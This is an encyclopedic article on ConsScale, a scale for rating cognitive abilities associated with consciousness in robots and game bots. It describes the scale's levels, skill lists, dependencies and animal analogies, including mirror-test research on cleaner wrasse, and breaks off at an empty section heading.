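# ConsScale: a scale for rating machine consciousness and its use on game bots and robots

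## What ConsScale was meant to measure

ConsScale is a scale for rating how far an artificial agent, such as a robot or a program that plays a video game, has the cognitive abilities that people associate with consciousness. Raúl Arrabales, Agapito Ledezma and Araceli Sanchis, computer scientists at Carlos III University of Madrid, published the first version in 2008 and continued developing the scale until 2012. It has thirteen levels, from -1 ("disembodied") to 11 ("super-conscious"), and an agent holds a level only if it also meets the requirements of every level below. According to the ConsScale home page, a rating gives the agent's level, a chart of its strengths and weaknesses (its cognitive profile) and a numerical score, which runs from 0 to 1000.

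ConsScale was meant to rate an agent's abilities in attention, memory, emotion, planning and knowledge of itself and others, and how well those abilities work together. Its designers set aside the question of whether the agent feels anything, so the scale is narrower than its name suggests.

### Machine consciousness around 2008

Machine consciousness is the field that tries to model consciousness in machines and, more ambitiously, to produce it. Arrabales Moreno's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation and Development of Consciousness in Artificial Cognitive Systems* (2011), adopts David Gamez's division of the field. Some researchers build machines that behave as conscious beings do. Others give machines the cognitive abilities associated with consciousness, or copy an architecture that, according to some theory, produces it. A few hope to build machines that really have experiences. The field was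 then small and new. Its researchers had held a yearly international meeting for about a decade, and their first dedicated journal started in 2009.

Researchers had many architectures, meaning plans of an agent's parts and how those parts exchange information. Ron Sun's CLARION separates skills that a person could not put into words from explicit knowledge, and gives each its own neural networks. Stan Franklin's LIDA follows global workspace theory, a psychological account of consciousness. Pentti Haikonen designed an architecture around his own type of artificial neuron. Most projects concentrated on one function, such as attention or emotion, and it was unclear how to combine their results.

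Researchers also had no agreed way to tell which machine consciousness project had got further. Doctors grade consciousness with instruments such as the Glasgow Coma Scale, which is used for injured patients, but these depend on the patient having a human body and brain. Arrabales Moreno says that surveys of machine consciousness did not usually list evaluation among the field's main areas.

### Agents, bodies and two senses of "conscious"

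An agent, in this literature, takes in information from its own body and its surroundings, processes it and acts accordingly. In *ConsScale*, Arrabales Moreno, Ledezma Espino and Sanchis de Miguel (2008) adapted a generic description by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, so that every agent has a body, sensors, effectors for acting, a memory, and machinery that coordinates sensing with acting. Each part is defined by its function, which any hardware or software may carry out, in one place or spread over many.

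Two properties of agents matter for the scale. An agent is embodied if a boundary separates what it controls directly from its environment, which it controls only indirectly. It is situated if its actions affect the environment in ways that change what it senses next. Neither property requires a physical body. A character in a video game has a body in this sense, and the game map is its environment. Without this generous notion of embodiment, the scale would not apply to game bots. ConsScale's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, an undated page, goes further and accepts programs that operate on the web, for which sending a message counts as a physical action.

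Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis also rely on a distinction that the philosopher Ned Block drew in 1995. Access consciousness means that information is available for reasoning, speech and deliberate action. Phenomenal consciousness means that there is something it is like to have an experience, such as the painfulness of a pain. The first paper on the scale, *Criteria for Consciousness in Artificial Intelligent Agents*, illustrates the difference with prosopagnosia, a condition in which people with brain injuries cannot consciously recognise faces. Patients feel no familiarity when they see a close relative, but their brains still process the face, and many can make some use of what they know about the person without being aware of it.

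The philosopher David Chalmers drew a related distinction between the "easy" problems of consciousness and the "hard" problem. The easy problems are to explain how a creature attends, combines information or reports its own states. They are easy only in the sense that describing the mechanism would solve them. The hard problem is to explain why any of this comes with subjective experience, and it is far from obvious that describing a mechanism could do that.

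A rating that covers both brains and computers also requires functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever material it occurs in. Arrabales Moreno adopts a strong form of this view as a working hypothesis: consciousness resembles a software process, and any substrate that can perform the right computation can generate it. He also mentions the opposing view of Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose, who trace experience to quantum effects inside neurons. If they are right, an ordinary computer running the right program would still have no experience. He does not settle the dispute, and he concedes at the end of the thesis that more conclusive results would require experiments on machines of level 7 or above, which did not exist.

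Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, fits this outlook well because it treats consciousness as a way of handling information, which a programmer can try to build. In this theory, the mind consists of many specialised processors that work unconsciously and at the same time. They form coalitions and compete for a place in a working memory of very limited capacity. Attention selects what gets in, and the selected content becomes conscious in the access sense because it is made available to all the other processors.

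### Easy problems first

Arrabales Moreno states the aim most fully in his thesis. He treats consciousness as one "grand function" that results when many cognitive abilities work together, and ConsScale is meant to rate how far an agent has progressed in integrating them. He calls this a partial view of consciousness because it does not deal directly with experience. The scale is also meant to give engineers a roadmap, a proposed order in which to build abilities into a machine.

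He bases his case for starting with the easy problems on biology, arguing that consciousness first develops out of a body's interactions with its environment. Humans can have experiences that lead to no behaviour, as in daydreaming, but only because they have already acquired the cognitive abilities those experiences depend on. If machines develop in the same way, it makes little sense to aim for one that has experiences before it can attend, plan or learn. He also cites Daniel Dennett's idea that the hard problem may look quite different once all the easy ones are solved.

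Daydreaming shows something about how humans come to have experiences without behaviour, but it does not show that a machine must follow the same route. In their first paper of 2008, Arrabales and colleagues supposed that access and phenomenal consciousness grow together in animals, but that in artificial agents every combination of the two was possible in principle. By the end of 2009, their working hypothesis was that the two would develop together in machines as well. The change matters because a high rating is at least indirect evidence of experience if the two develop together, but evidence only of cognitive ability if they can develop separately. Arrabales Moreno left this question to later research, and hoped that rating the same machines with ConsScale and with measures of phenomenal consciousness would show whether the results correlate.

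He also proposed that if a measure assigned a high level to machines that did not behave accordingly, researchers would have to revise the hypotheses behind it. This is a sensible rule for a scale of abilities, but it can only catch errors that show up in behaviour.

The thesis separates function from experience less clearly than the stated aim suggests. Arrabales Moreno identifies a chain of abilities, from level 4 to level 10, as an order in which "artificial qualia" might develop. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, but he uses "artificial qualia" to mean a specification of the content that a system's experience would have. He does not claim that the system feels it.

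### Why existing tests would not do

What should a measure for machines look like? Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis (2009), in *Strategies for Measuring Machine Consciousness*, set six requirements:

- It applies to any implementation, whatever the substrate or technology.
- It does not depend on the domain for which someone built the machine.
- Present-day computers can calculate it in a reasonable time.
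- It grades consciousness, in both qualitative and quantitative terms.
- It describes several dimensions, because a single total would hide too much.
- It looks at the inner workings as well as the behaviour, so that pre-programmed tricks cannot fool it.

The tests then available fell short of this list in different ways. In Alan Turing's test of 1950, a machine passes if its written conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. Arrabales Moreno and colleagues object that it considers only behaviour and applies only at the human level, so it cannot grade anything lower. Igor Aleksander and Barry Dunmall had proposed five axioms for a conscious agent: depiction (a sense of being in a place), imagination, attention, planning and emotion. Arrabales Moreno and colleagues object that such proposals are pass-or-fail tests and not gradual scales, so an agent with four of the five abilities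 fails just as an agent with none does. Measures of information integration are graded. The best known, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's Φ (phi), expresses how much information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. Arrabales Moreno says that Φ takes too much computation to be practical, and he points out that it covers only integration, whereas he wanted to know how well integration turns into adaptive behaviour. He meant ConsScale to complement such measures and thought a complete evaluation would need both.

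ConsScale does not fully meet its designers' own list of criteria either. Its definitions are general, and the ConsScale FAQ explains that whoever applies the scale has to devise concrete tests for their domain. Agents from different domains therefore take different tests.

The roadmap was meant to answer questions that no pass-or-fail test can answer: which combination of abilities a human-like mind needs, which of them an engineer could leave out, and which should come first. ConsScale's creators copy the order in which they believe consciousness evolved. An engineer would, for instance, build agents that model the minds of others (level 8) before attempting agents with full social intelligence (level 9). The creators accept that other roadmaps are possible and that theirs may not be the best. Arrabales Moreno also admits that a scale modelled on humans would misjudge any form of consciousness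 radically unlike the human one.

### From the workshop papers to the thesis

The scale first appeared in *Criteria for Consciousness in Artificial Intelligent Agents*, a paper presented at a workshop in Estoril, Portugal, on 12 May 2008. A second paper followed the same year at a Nokia workshop on machine consciousness in Helsinki. Both papers describe all thirteen ranks but give no numerical score.

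Arrabales and colleagues changed their minds on several points even between these two papers. They called level 3 "Rational" in the Estoril paper and "Adaptive" in the Helsinki paper. The Estoril paper includes a concept of "I-Consciousness" (I for integrative), which stands for whatever useful functions phenomenal consciousness serves in animals, such as binding separate perceptions into one coherent story. They left this concept out of the Helsinki paper, where they described their approach as purely functional and added emotion to the functions that characterise a conscious agent. In the Estoril paper they called the Turing test the obvious test for level 10, the human-like level, but in the Helsinki paper they held that observing behaviour from outside is not enough even at that level.

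The three authors introduced the score in 2009, the year they presented *Establishing a Roadmap and Metrics for Conscious Machines Development* in Hong Kong and *Assessing and Characterizing the Cognitive Power of Machine Consciousness Implementations* at a symposium in the United States. *ConsScale* (2010), a long article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, combined the levels and the score. In its abstract, they call the score "orientative", a rough guide for comparing agents, and leave the likelihood of phenomenal states for discussion elsewhere. Arrabales Moreno defended his thesis, advised by Ledezma and Sanchis, in February 2011, and a book chapter applying the scale to game bots came out in 2012.

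In the 2008 version of ConsScale, an agent had to show a characteristic behaviour for each level from 2 upwards, such as a reflex at level 2 or recognising itself in a mirror at level 7, although its developers could think of no conclusive test for level 11. The biggest change in later versions was to replace these behaviours with a list of cognitive skills for each level. A cognitive skill is a generic ability with a code made of its level and a running number. Self-recognition, for example, is CS7,4.

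The list of skills changed between versions, which affects ratings. In an example in the ConsScale FAQ, a bot for the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004 completes level 3 with two skills, CS3,1 and CS3,2. In the 2011 thesis, another bot for the same game has six level 3 skills but ranks at level 2 because it lacks a seventh. A ConsScale level therefore means little unless the reader knows which version produced it. Unless another version is named, the descriptions and formulas below come from the thesis, which sets out the levels, skills, arithmetic and evaluation procedures together.

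## The levels and the skills each one requires

An agent needs certain parts and cognitive skills to hold a ConsScale level. An evaluator looks inside the system for the parts and watches its behavior for the skills.

The designers often count only twelve of the thirteen levels, because they use level -1 only as a point of reference. Levels -1, 0 and 1 have no cognitive skills, and the other ten have 48 between them. *Assessing and Characterizing the Cognitive Power of Machine Consciousness Implementations* (Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis, 2009) also treats level 11 as purely conceptual, which leaves nine levels, from 2 to 10, for practical use.

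### The parts of an agent

The abstract architecture starts from the five basic parts of any agent: body (B), sensors (S), effectors (A), memory (M) and sensorimotor coordination (R), which links sensing to acting. Exteroceptive sensors detect the surroundings, and proprioceptive sensors detect the state of the agent's own body. The architecture also includes eight more advanced mechanisms, such as attention and a model of the self, and each level from 4 upwards adds exactly one of them.

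In keeping with their view of consciousness as one "grand function", the designers do not hold any single part responsible for it.

| Level | Name | Part added | Number of skills | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | Disembodied | None (no clear boundary with the surroundings) | 0 | None |
| 0 | Isolated | Body (B) | 0 | None |
| 1 | Decontrolled | Sensors (S) and effectors (A), idle or unconnected | 0 | None |
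| 2 | Reactive | Sensorimotor coordination (R) | 1 | Fixed reflexes |
| 3 | Adaptive | Memory (M) and proprioceptive sensors | 7 | Learning new reflexes, orienting itself |
| 4 | Attentional | Attention mechanism (Att) | 5 | Attack and escape |
| 5 | Executive | Management of several contexts in memory (Mn) | 6 | Switching between tasks |
| 6 | Emotional | Assessment of its own state (SsA) | 6 | Applying a lesson from one task to others |
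| 7 | Self-conscious | Model of the self (I) | 8 | Recognising itself, using tools |
| 8 | Empathic | Models of other selves (O) | 6 | Cooperating, making tools |
| 9 | Social | Accurate communication (AR) | 5 | Lying, cunning, leadership |
| 10 | Human-like | Accurate verbal communication (AVR) | 3 | Accurate speech, complex culture |
| 11 | Super-conscious | Coordination of several streams of consciousness (Rn) | 1 | Several conscious conversations at once |

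### Levels -1 to 3: from an inert body to learned reflexes

Something at level -1 has no clear boundary with its surroundings, so there is no agent to rate yet. Arrabales calls such things "proto-agents" in the undated page *ConsScale Levels of Consciousness*. Level 0 adds an inert body, physical or simulated, with a definite boundary. Level 1 adds sensors and effectors that either do not work or have no working connection with each other. A robot with a working camera and wheels but no program to link them would be at level 1. An evaluator can assign these three levels from the parts alone, and Arrabales Moreno and colleagues think behavioural tests make no sense at these levels.

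At level 2, a fixed rule links sensors to effectors, so the same stimulus always produces the same response. The agent has no explicit memory and cannot learn, although a population of such agents could adapt over generations if they copied themselves with mutations. Level 2 is the first level at which an agent is situated, because its actions change what it senses next.

Level 3 adds memory. The agent's response depends on what it remembers and senses, and it can acquire new reflexes. It also needs proprioceptive sensors to pass information about its internal state to the coordinating machinery, so that this state can influence its actions. For example, a robot that reads its own battery charge can respond differently to the same obstacle when the charge is low. The scale's designers do not count this as self-awareness. In their first paper, Arrabales and colleagues placed most "belief-desire-intention"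 agents at this level. These programs choose actions by consulting stored desires, intentions and beliefs about the world.

Five of the seven skills at level 3 fit the level's description poorly: selecting relevant sensory information, selecting relevant actions, selecting relevant memories, judging the selected things as good or bad, and choosing what to store. The designers say the attention mechanism makes selecting and judging possible, but agents have that mechanism only from level 4. The mismatch arose because all five were level 4 skills in 2009, and the designers later moved them down a level but left the descriptions of both levels much as they were. Perhaps a level 3 agent selects by a built-in filter, whereas a level 4 agent can direct its attention, but the definitions do not make that distinction.

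### Levels 4 and 5: attention and competing goals

At level 4, an attention mechanism directs the agent's sensors and effectors at a selected part of its surroundings. The agent still senses the rest but does not process it explicitly. It judges whatever it attends to by its own goals, and in ConsScale this judgement is a primitive emotion. A positive judgement makes the agent approach or bond with the object, and a negative one makes it keep its distance. These responses lead to the level's typical behaviours, such as pursuit and escape.

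Attention also changes how the agent learns. In *ConsScale Levels of Consciousness*, Arrabales distinguishes explicit learning about the object or event the agent is attending to from the implicit learning of reflexes, which carries over from level 3. A level 4 agent learns by trial and error and revises its judgements as it goes. It can check its progress towards a single goal and plan its next few actions. It also represents where objects are relative to itself.

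Level 5 adds the ability to keep several contexts in memory. The agent can suspend one task, work on another and return to the first, which psychologists call set shifting. It prioritizes its goals and makes plans that take all of them into account. It now has emotions about its own actions as well as about objects and events, so it can learn which actions bring rewards. It gives more time and effort to the most rewarding tasks. It can also combine several senses into distinct percepts with "grounded" meaning, which the agent has learned from its own interactions with the world.

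Levels 4 and 5 require less than the word "emotion" suggests. In the *ConsScale Generic Calculator* (2016), an online form for rating agents, Arrabales gives "emotional learning" as another name for reinforcement learning, a standard technique in which a program adjusts its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward. An agent can therefore meet the emotional requirements of both levels by scoring things as good or bad and acting on the scores.

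The definitions are also unclear about when an agent begins to assess itself. The description of level 5 already includes the self-assessment mechanism (SsA), which measures how well the agent is doing on its pending goals, but the architecture gains that part only at level 6. Arrabales Moreno and colleagues wrote in their 2008 Helsinki paper that it was present even at level 4. The skills suggest that self-assessment develops gradually, since the agent evaluates its progress on one goal at level 4, its progress on several goals at level 5 and its overall state at level 6. On that reading, the part added at level 6 is the global form of self-assessment. However, an evaluator who finds a self-assessing component in a real system has no clear rule for assigning it to a level.

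### Level 6: the first level the designers call conscious

Up to level 5, the agent's emotions concern things in the world and its own actions. At level 6, it also evaluates its own state and its relation to its surroundings, and the designers call the results global or "background" emotions. These emotions affect the agent's body, and the agent represents those effects. The designers call these representations feelings, following the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who distinguishes an emotion from the organism's registering of how the emotion affects it.

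The designers call level 6 the first at which an agent is to some extent conscious because, they argue, a sense of "I know" appears in the agent when it maps the effects of emotions on its own body. They deny that it is self-conscious, because it uses information about its own condition in its decisions but has no explicit symbol for itself. In the earlier Estoril paper, however, Arrabales and colleagues described level 6 agents as conscious "in the sense of self-awareness".

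Two hypothetical robots illustrate what level 6 is supposed to add. The first is a humanoid that touches things with its hand. Only the hand registers contact when it touches a foreign object, but when it touches the robot's own arm, the arm registers contact too, so the robot can work out which things belong to its body and are under its direct control. The second is a loading robot that has come to fear loads of more than 500 kilograms. At level 5 it would learn to avoid such a load in one particular task, while at level 6 it would conclude that it cannot handle such weights and avoid them even in tasks it has never tried.

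Both robots have useful abilities, and the second learns better than its level 5 counterpart, but it is harder to see why either should have a sense of "I know". Arrabales Moreno and colleagues rely on Damasio for this step and don't argue for it separately. The scale also sets no minimum for the skill. A program that records how its own processing slows down after a series of failures represents, in a weak sense, how a bad evaluation affects it. The evaluator's choice of test determines whether that counts as a feeling and therefore, in practice, where the scale's conscious levels begin.

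### Levels 7 and 8: a model of oneself and of others

At level 7, the agent gains an explicit model of itself, which it can use in its reasoning. It can now have what the philosopher David Rosenthal calls higher-order thoughts: thoughts about thoughts, and in particular thoughts about itself. It can include itself as an actor in its plans and learn afterwards whether a plan was good for it. It imagines, in the sense that it runs internal simulations to predict the results of actions it might take.

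The designers place tool use at this level because they say an agent has to see itself as a character in the plan before it can learn to use a tool. To support this, Arrabales Moreno and colleagues cite a study by Sasaki and colleagues of monkeys learning a tool-use movement. The level's reference test is the mirror test, for which they cite an experiment that Takeno, Inaba and Suzuki designed in 2005 to find out whether a robot can recognise its own reflection.

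A level 8 agent applies the same kind of model to others. It treats them as selves with their own intentions, so it can predict them, imitate them and pursue common goals with them. It also takes them into account when it makes plans.

Level 8 agents can also make new tools. In both the Helsinki paper and *ConsScale Levels of Consciousness*, an agent needs models of others before it can learn to use tools, even though learning to use tools is already a level 7 skill. The 2011 version removes this contradiction by making learning to use tools through imitation a level 8 skill.

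### Levels 9 to 11: society, language and beyond

At level 9, an agent can be aware that another agent may know its beliefs, desires and intentions. This makes deliberate lying possible, since a liar has to track what the other agent believes about the liar's own mind. ConsScale classes lying and cunning as "Machiavellian strategies", meaning clever ways of managing others, and lists leadership as another typical behaviour. The level adds to the architecture a mechanism for communicating internal states accurately.

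Level 10 adds accurate communication in words. An agent at this level can extend its knowledge through external means such as writing, develop technology and change its environment profoundly. Level 10 is only slightly different from level 9, whose description already includes language. In the Helsinki paper, Arrabales Moreno and colleagues gave the two levels the same architecture and attributed the difference to culture, which changes how a level 10 agent uses its mind. The 2011 version gives each level its own communication mechanism, but the two definitions differ only in the word "verbal".

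Level 11, the super-conscious agent, is speculative and has no known biological counterpart. Such an agent would run several streams of consciousness in one body, with a single self and a mechanism for dividing attention and access to the body among the streams. It could hold several conversations at once, all consciously, and use what it learned in one almost immediately in the others.

Three of the eight skills at levels 9 and 10 are awkward requirements for a single agent. CS9,4 is the ability of groups to develop a culture, and CS10,3 is their ability to develop a civilisation with advanced culture and technology, although the scale is mainly meant for individuals. To test these two skills, an evaluator would have to build a community of such agents and wait for the results, or else guess. The third, CS10,2, is the ability to pass the Turing test, which is a test rather than a separate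 ability. Its inclusion is surprising because the designers had criticised the test for measuring only behaviour. Arrabales and colleagues conceded in 2009 that the higher levels are hard to test, and that levels 9 and 10 would need extremely complex environments such as the real world.

### The full list of skills

The following table paraphrases all 48 skills of the 2011 version. Arrabales uses the same list in the online calculator.

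| Level | Cognitive skills |
|---|---|
| 2 | CS2,1: fixed reflexes |
| 3 | CS3,1: acquiring new reflexes on its own; CS3,2: using proprioception to adapt its responses; CS3,3: selecting relevant sensory information; CS3,4: selecting relevant motor information; CS3,5: selecting relevant memories; CS3,6: judging selected objects or events as good or bad; CS3,7: choosing what to store in memory |
| 4 | CS4,1: trial-and-error learning, with revised judgements; CS4,2: behaviour aimed at a target, such as following or fleeing; CS4,3: evaluating its performance on a single goal; CS4,4: planning the next few actions; CS4,5: representing where perceived objects are relative to itself |
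| 5 | CS5,1: switching between tasks; CS5,2: pursuing several goals; CS5,3: evaluating its performance on several goals; CS5,4: reinforcement learning; CS5,5: planning with all active goals in view; CS5,6: forming mental content with grounded meaning |
| 6 | CS6,1: assessing its own state; CS6,2: effects of these emotions on its body; CS6,3: representing those effects (feelings); CS6,4: keeping an accurate, current map of its body; CS6,5: generalising the lessons it has learned; CS6,6: representing a flow of percepts that includes its own state |
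| 7 | CS7,1: relating the self to perception; CS7,2: relating the self to action; CS7,3: relating the self to feelings; CS7,4: self-recognition; CS7,5: planning with itself as an actor; CS7,6: using imagined states in planning; CS7,7: learning to use tools; CS7,8: representing its mental content and reporting it to itself |
| 8 | CS8,1: modelling others as selves with intentions; CS8,2: learning by imitating a peer; CS8,3: collaborating towards a common goal; CS8,4: making plans that take others into account; CS8,5: making new tools; CS8,6: mental images that include others and its relation to them |
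| 9 | CS9,1: Machiavellian strategies such as lying; CS9,2: learning new strategies of this kind; CS9,3: communicating mental content accurately; CS9,4: groups able to develop a culture; CS9,5: adapting the environment to its needs |
| 10 | CS10,1: accurate verbal report and advanced language; CS10,2: passing the Turing test; CS10,3: groups able to develop a civilisation with advanced culture and technology |
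| 11 | CS11,1: managing several streams of consciousness |

The version that Arrabales and colleagues presented in 2009 had 44 skills. The designers moved five skills from level 4 to level 3 and one, adapting the environment, from level 10 to level 9. They also added four skills (CS5,6; CS6,6; CS7,8; and CS8,6) that concern the mental content an agent can form, follow over time or report to itself. In 2008, they had already endorsed a similar condition from Pentti Haikonen, that a conscious system must be able to report its mental content to itself and to others.

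### Four strands

The skills come from four broad abilities that, according to the designers, characterise a conscious agent: emotion, high-level control of perception and action, theory of mind, and learning. High-level control, which psychologists call executive function, includes attention, planning and keeping to a goal despite distractions. Each ability develops in steps, and each step includes all the earlier ones.

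The emotional strand starts at level 4 with plain emotion, which is a good-or-bad judgement. At level 6 the agent has feelings, meaning it represents what an emotion does to its body. The third step is conscious feeling, which best matches CS7,3, the skill of relating feelings to the self. The last step is simulating emotions on purpose. No listed skill covers this directly, but the closest is deception at level 9.

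In the strand of perception and action, the order is perception, adaptation, attention, task switching, planning and imagination. An agent at level 2 perceives and reacts, and one at level 7 can try out actions in its imagination before taking them. The skill list doesn't follow this order exactly, since basic planning appears at level 4, before task switching, and only the advanced planning of level 5 comes after it.

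Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and to others. Its strand follows four stages that the developmental psychologist Michael Lewis proposed for children, and it is the most orderly of the four, with one stage for each level from 6 to 9:

- "I know" (level 6): the agent registers its own state.
- "I know I know" (level 7): it has an explicit model of itself and can think about its own thoughts.
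- "I know you know" (level 8): it attributes a mind to others.
- "I know you know I know" (level 9): it takes into account what others think about its own mind.

The learning strand runs from trial and error (level 4) through reinforcement (level 5), generalisation (level 6) and tool use (level 7) to social learning (levels 8 and 9). Machines learn reflexes at level 3, before this strand officially starts.

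The strands explain why skills that look unrelated share a level. The designers expect abilities to strengthen one another when an agent combines them, an effect they call synergy. Tool use at level 7 is the clearest example because it combines planning from one strand with the model of the self from another. To reflect this synergy, each additional skill at a level adds more to the score than the one before.

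### Which skills depend on which

The designers also state which skills an agent needs before it can have others. For example, they write CS6,4 < CS7,4 to mean that self-recognition (CS7,4) requires an accurate map of the body (CS6,4). An agent with no record of its own shape and posture would have little to compare with a figure in a mirror.

The relation "<" is a strict partial order, which means that it has these properties:

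- No skill depends on itself.
- If one skill depends on another, the second does not depend on the first.
- Dependence carries over. If A requires B and B requires C, then A requires C.
- Some pairs of skills have no order between them. This is what makes the order partial.

Two skills of the same level never depend on each other, and no skill depends on one from a higher level. The designers draw the whole order as a Hasse diagram, in which each skill is a point and every arrow runs upwards from a skill to one that requires it. The theory-of-mind strand makes up a large part of the diagram. Its 17 skills form a chain, which the designers write as follows:

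CS6,1–6 < CS7,1–5 < CS8,1–4 < CS9,1–2

Because dependence carries over, an agent cannot reach the fourth of Lewis's stages without the second.

These dependencies are claims about how minds work, and a single counterexample would refute any one of them. For example, an engineer could train a robot's image-recognition program on photographs of the robot, which could then identify itself in a mirror without any map of its body. The scale's designers might reply that this is not real self-recognition, but their wording of the skill does not exclude it. They also advise evaluators to design high-level tests, where possible, so that an agent can pass only if it has nearly all the lower skills. Such tests protect well against tricks, but their results cannot show whether the dependencies are real, because an agent that had a higher skill without the lower skills it supposedly requires would fail.

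### The cumulative requirement

Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it, and an agent's nominal level is the highest one it fully meets. An agent therefore needs 13 skills for level 4, 25 for level 6, 33 for level 7 and 47 for level 10, along with the parts each level requires. Arrabales's calculator displays an "architectural level" next to the ConsScale level, so a user can see when an agent has parts but lacks the matching skills.

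Suppose agent A has every skill of levels 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 but lacks some level 4 skills. Agent B has every skill of levels 2, 3 and 4 and none above. A's nominal level is 3 and B's is 4, although A can do far more. A's extra skills raise its numerical score. Arrabales and colleagues call agents like A "anomalous".

This rule is stricter than the partial order of skill dependencies because it requires an agent to have all the skills of one level before it gets credit for the next. The theory-of-mind chain, for example, does not include tool use (CS7,7), so an agent might have every skill in that chain, up to telling lies, and still be unable to learn to use a tool. It would then fail level 7, and therefore levels 8 and 9.

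Arrabales Moreno and colleagues defend this decision by arguing that imagination is useless for building a conscious agent if the agent cannot adapt to its environment or explore it. The argument is plausible for imagination and adaptation, which are several levels apart and closely related. It is less convincing for tool use and lying, but the rule applies equally to every missing skill.

The *ConsScale Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* page describes a real Unreal Tournament bot that had both skills then in level 3, six of the ten in level 4 and two of the five in level 5. Its nominal level was 3. In the 2011 numbering, five of its six level 4 skills belong to level 3, so the same bot would have all seven level 3 skills but only one of the five at level 4. Its nominal level would still be 3, but its share of the level 4 skills would fall from three fifths to one fifth without any change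 in what it can do.

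## Animals and children as the model for the order of levels

ConsScale's designers based the order of its levels on the evolution of animals and the development of children. For most levels, they named an animal and an age at which they thought a human is at roughly the same stage. Arrabales Moreno and colleagues published these comparisons in 2008, and Arrabales Moreno repeated them in his thesis.

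| Level | Biological example | Human age |
|---|---|---|
| -1 Disembodied | Amino acid in a protein | None |
| 0 Isolated | Isolated chromosome | None |
| 1 Decontrolled | Dead bacterium | None |
| 2 Reactive | Virus | None |
| 3 Adaptive | Earthworm | 1 month |
| 4 Attentional | Fish | 5 months |
| 5 Executive | Four-legged mammal | 9 months |
| 6 Emotional | Monkey | 1 year |
| 7 Self-conscious | Monkey | 18 months |
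| 8 Empathic | Chimpanzee | 2 years |
| 9 Social | Human | 4 years |
| 10 Human-like | Human | Adult |
| 11 Super-conscious | None | None |

The designers call the examples an "illustrative analogy" and report no tests of animals or children. Some of the choices are imprecise. For instance, the scale puts a dead bacterium at level 1 and a virus at level 2 but has no place for a live bacterium.

A badly chosen example would do little harm by itself, but a wrong order could mean that some of the dependencies between skills are wrong too. Arrabales Moreno says that he and his colleagues worked out those dependencies by considering child development and animal evolution.

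### What the order rests on

The designers rely on Michael Lewis's stages of child development for levels 6 to 9, and on Antonio Damasio for placing feelings after emotions. For level 7 they use the mirror test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup first gave to chimpanzees. The experimenter marks the animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, and watches whether it tries to touch or remove the mark. The designers also hold that doing generally comes before understanding, as when children speak before they learn any grammar.

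Child development is a better guide to the order of levels than a comparison of living animals, since a child goes through one stage after another. Living animals do not form such a sequence, because humans did not descend from modern monkeys, and today's fish have been evolving for as long as humans have since the two lines separated. Arrabales Moreno concedes that nobody has rigorously demonstrated the evolutionary approach to consciousness, although he thinks there is undeniably a hierarchy of cognitive abilities associated with evolution.

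Even a real sequence does not prove that the later steps depend on the earlier ones. Most children walk before they speak in sentences, but children who never walk can still learn to speak.

The broad order of the levels has some support. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) reports that laboratory tests of attention and working memory have given strong evidence of conscious processing in mammals and birds, but mixed or limited results in reptiles, amphibians, fish and insects. This roughly fits a scale with fish at level 4 and mammals from level 5 upwards. However, the tests need long training and may not suit the natural behaviour of every species. The designers' table also omits birds, which do well on these tests.

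### A fish that passes the mirror test

ConsScale places fish at level 4, but the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, appears to pass the reference test for level 7.

In the first experiment, Kohda and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, injected a brown, parasite-like mark under the skin of the fish's throats. Three of four fish scraped their throats on a surface after swimming in front of a mirror. De Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, found this behaviour hard to interpret and thought it was generous to call it self-inspection. He and Gallup also suspected that the fish could feel the mark.

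Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, tested these objections. None of eight new fish scraped its throat when it had no mark, a sham mark, or a brown mark with the mirror covered. All eight did so when they could see the brown mark in the mirror, on average 2.3 times an hour. Six more fish received green, blue and brown marks in turn, and scraped only at the brown one. Including the earlier four, 17 of 18 fish passed, compared with about 40% of 97 chimpanzees.

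The same researchers ran several other controls, each with six fish:

- When they injected the mark deeper, the fish scraped just as often without a mirror as with one. This suggests that fish can feel a deep mark but not the usual shallow one.
- When marked fish saw another marked fish through glass, none of them scraped. The sight of a "parasite" on someone else was not enough.
- When the researchers moved the mirror, the fish did not attack their reflections again, so they had not merely got used to a harmless fish in one corner of the tank.

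In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) then marked nine fish that had never seen a mirror. Seven attacked their reflections at first. All nine later made unusual movements in front of the mirror, apparently to check whether the reflection moved with them, and six scraped their throats within two hours. Sogawa and colleagues argue that this is too fast for the fish to have learned an association, so they must have had a sense of self beforehand.

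That inference is open to dispute. In a 2022 study, five of nine fish new to mirrors also scraped within two hours, though less often than experienced fish. Kohda and colleagues expected sceptics to count this against self-recognition, since Gallup holds that an animal should not respond to the mark until it has learned what a mirror shows. Yet much the same behaviour is the main evidence in the other paper.

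*The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces* (2024) reports that wrasse at first attacked photographs of strangers and of themselves alike. After passing the mirror test, they were much less aggressive towards their own photograph than towards a stranger's. A photograph does not move with the fish, so matching movements cannot fully explain the difference. The fish might still have learned only that this particular face is harmless.

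If the wrasse recognises itself, it has skill CS7,4, although the designers' example puts fish three levels lower. The wrasse is still consistent with at least one dependency that the designers propose, that self-recognition requires a map of one's own body. Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024) report in *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* that wrasse which have passed the mirror test form a mental image of their own size, so the two skills occur together in this fish.

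Cleaner wrasse also deceive other fish and predict their behavior, which resembles the skills of levels 8 and 9. This resemblance is weaker than the one in the mirror test, because a fish could probably deceive without the insight into other minds that lying at level 9 involves.

### Monkeys, apes, crows and crabs

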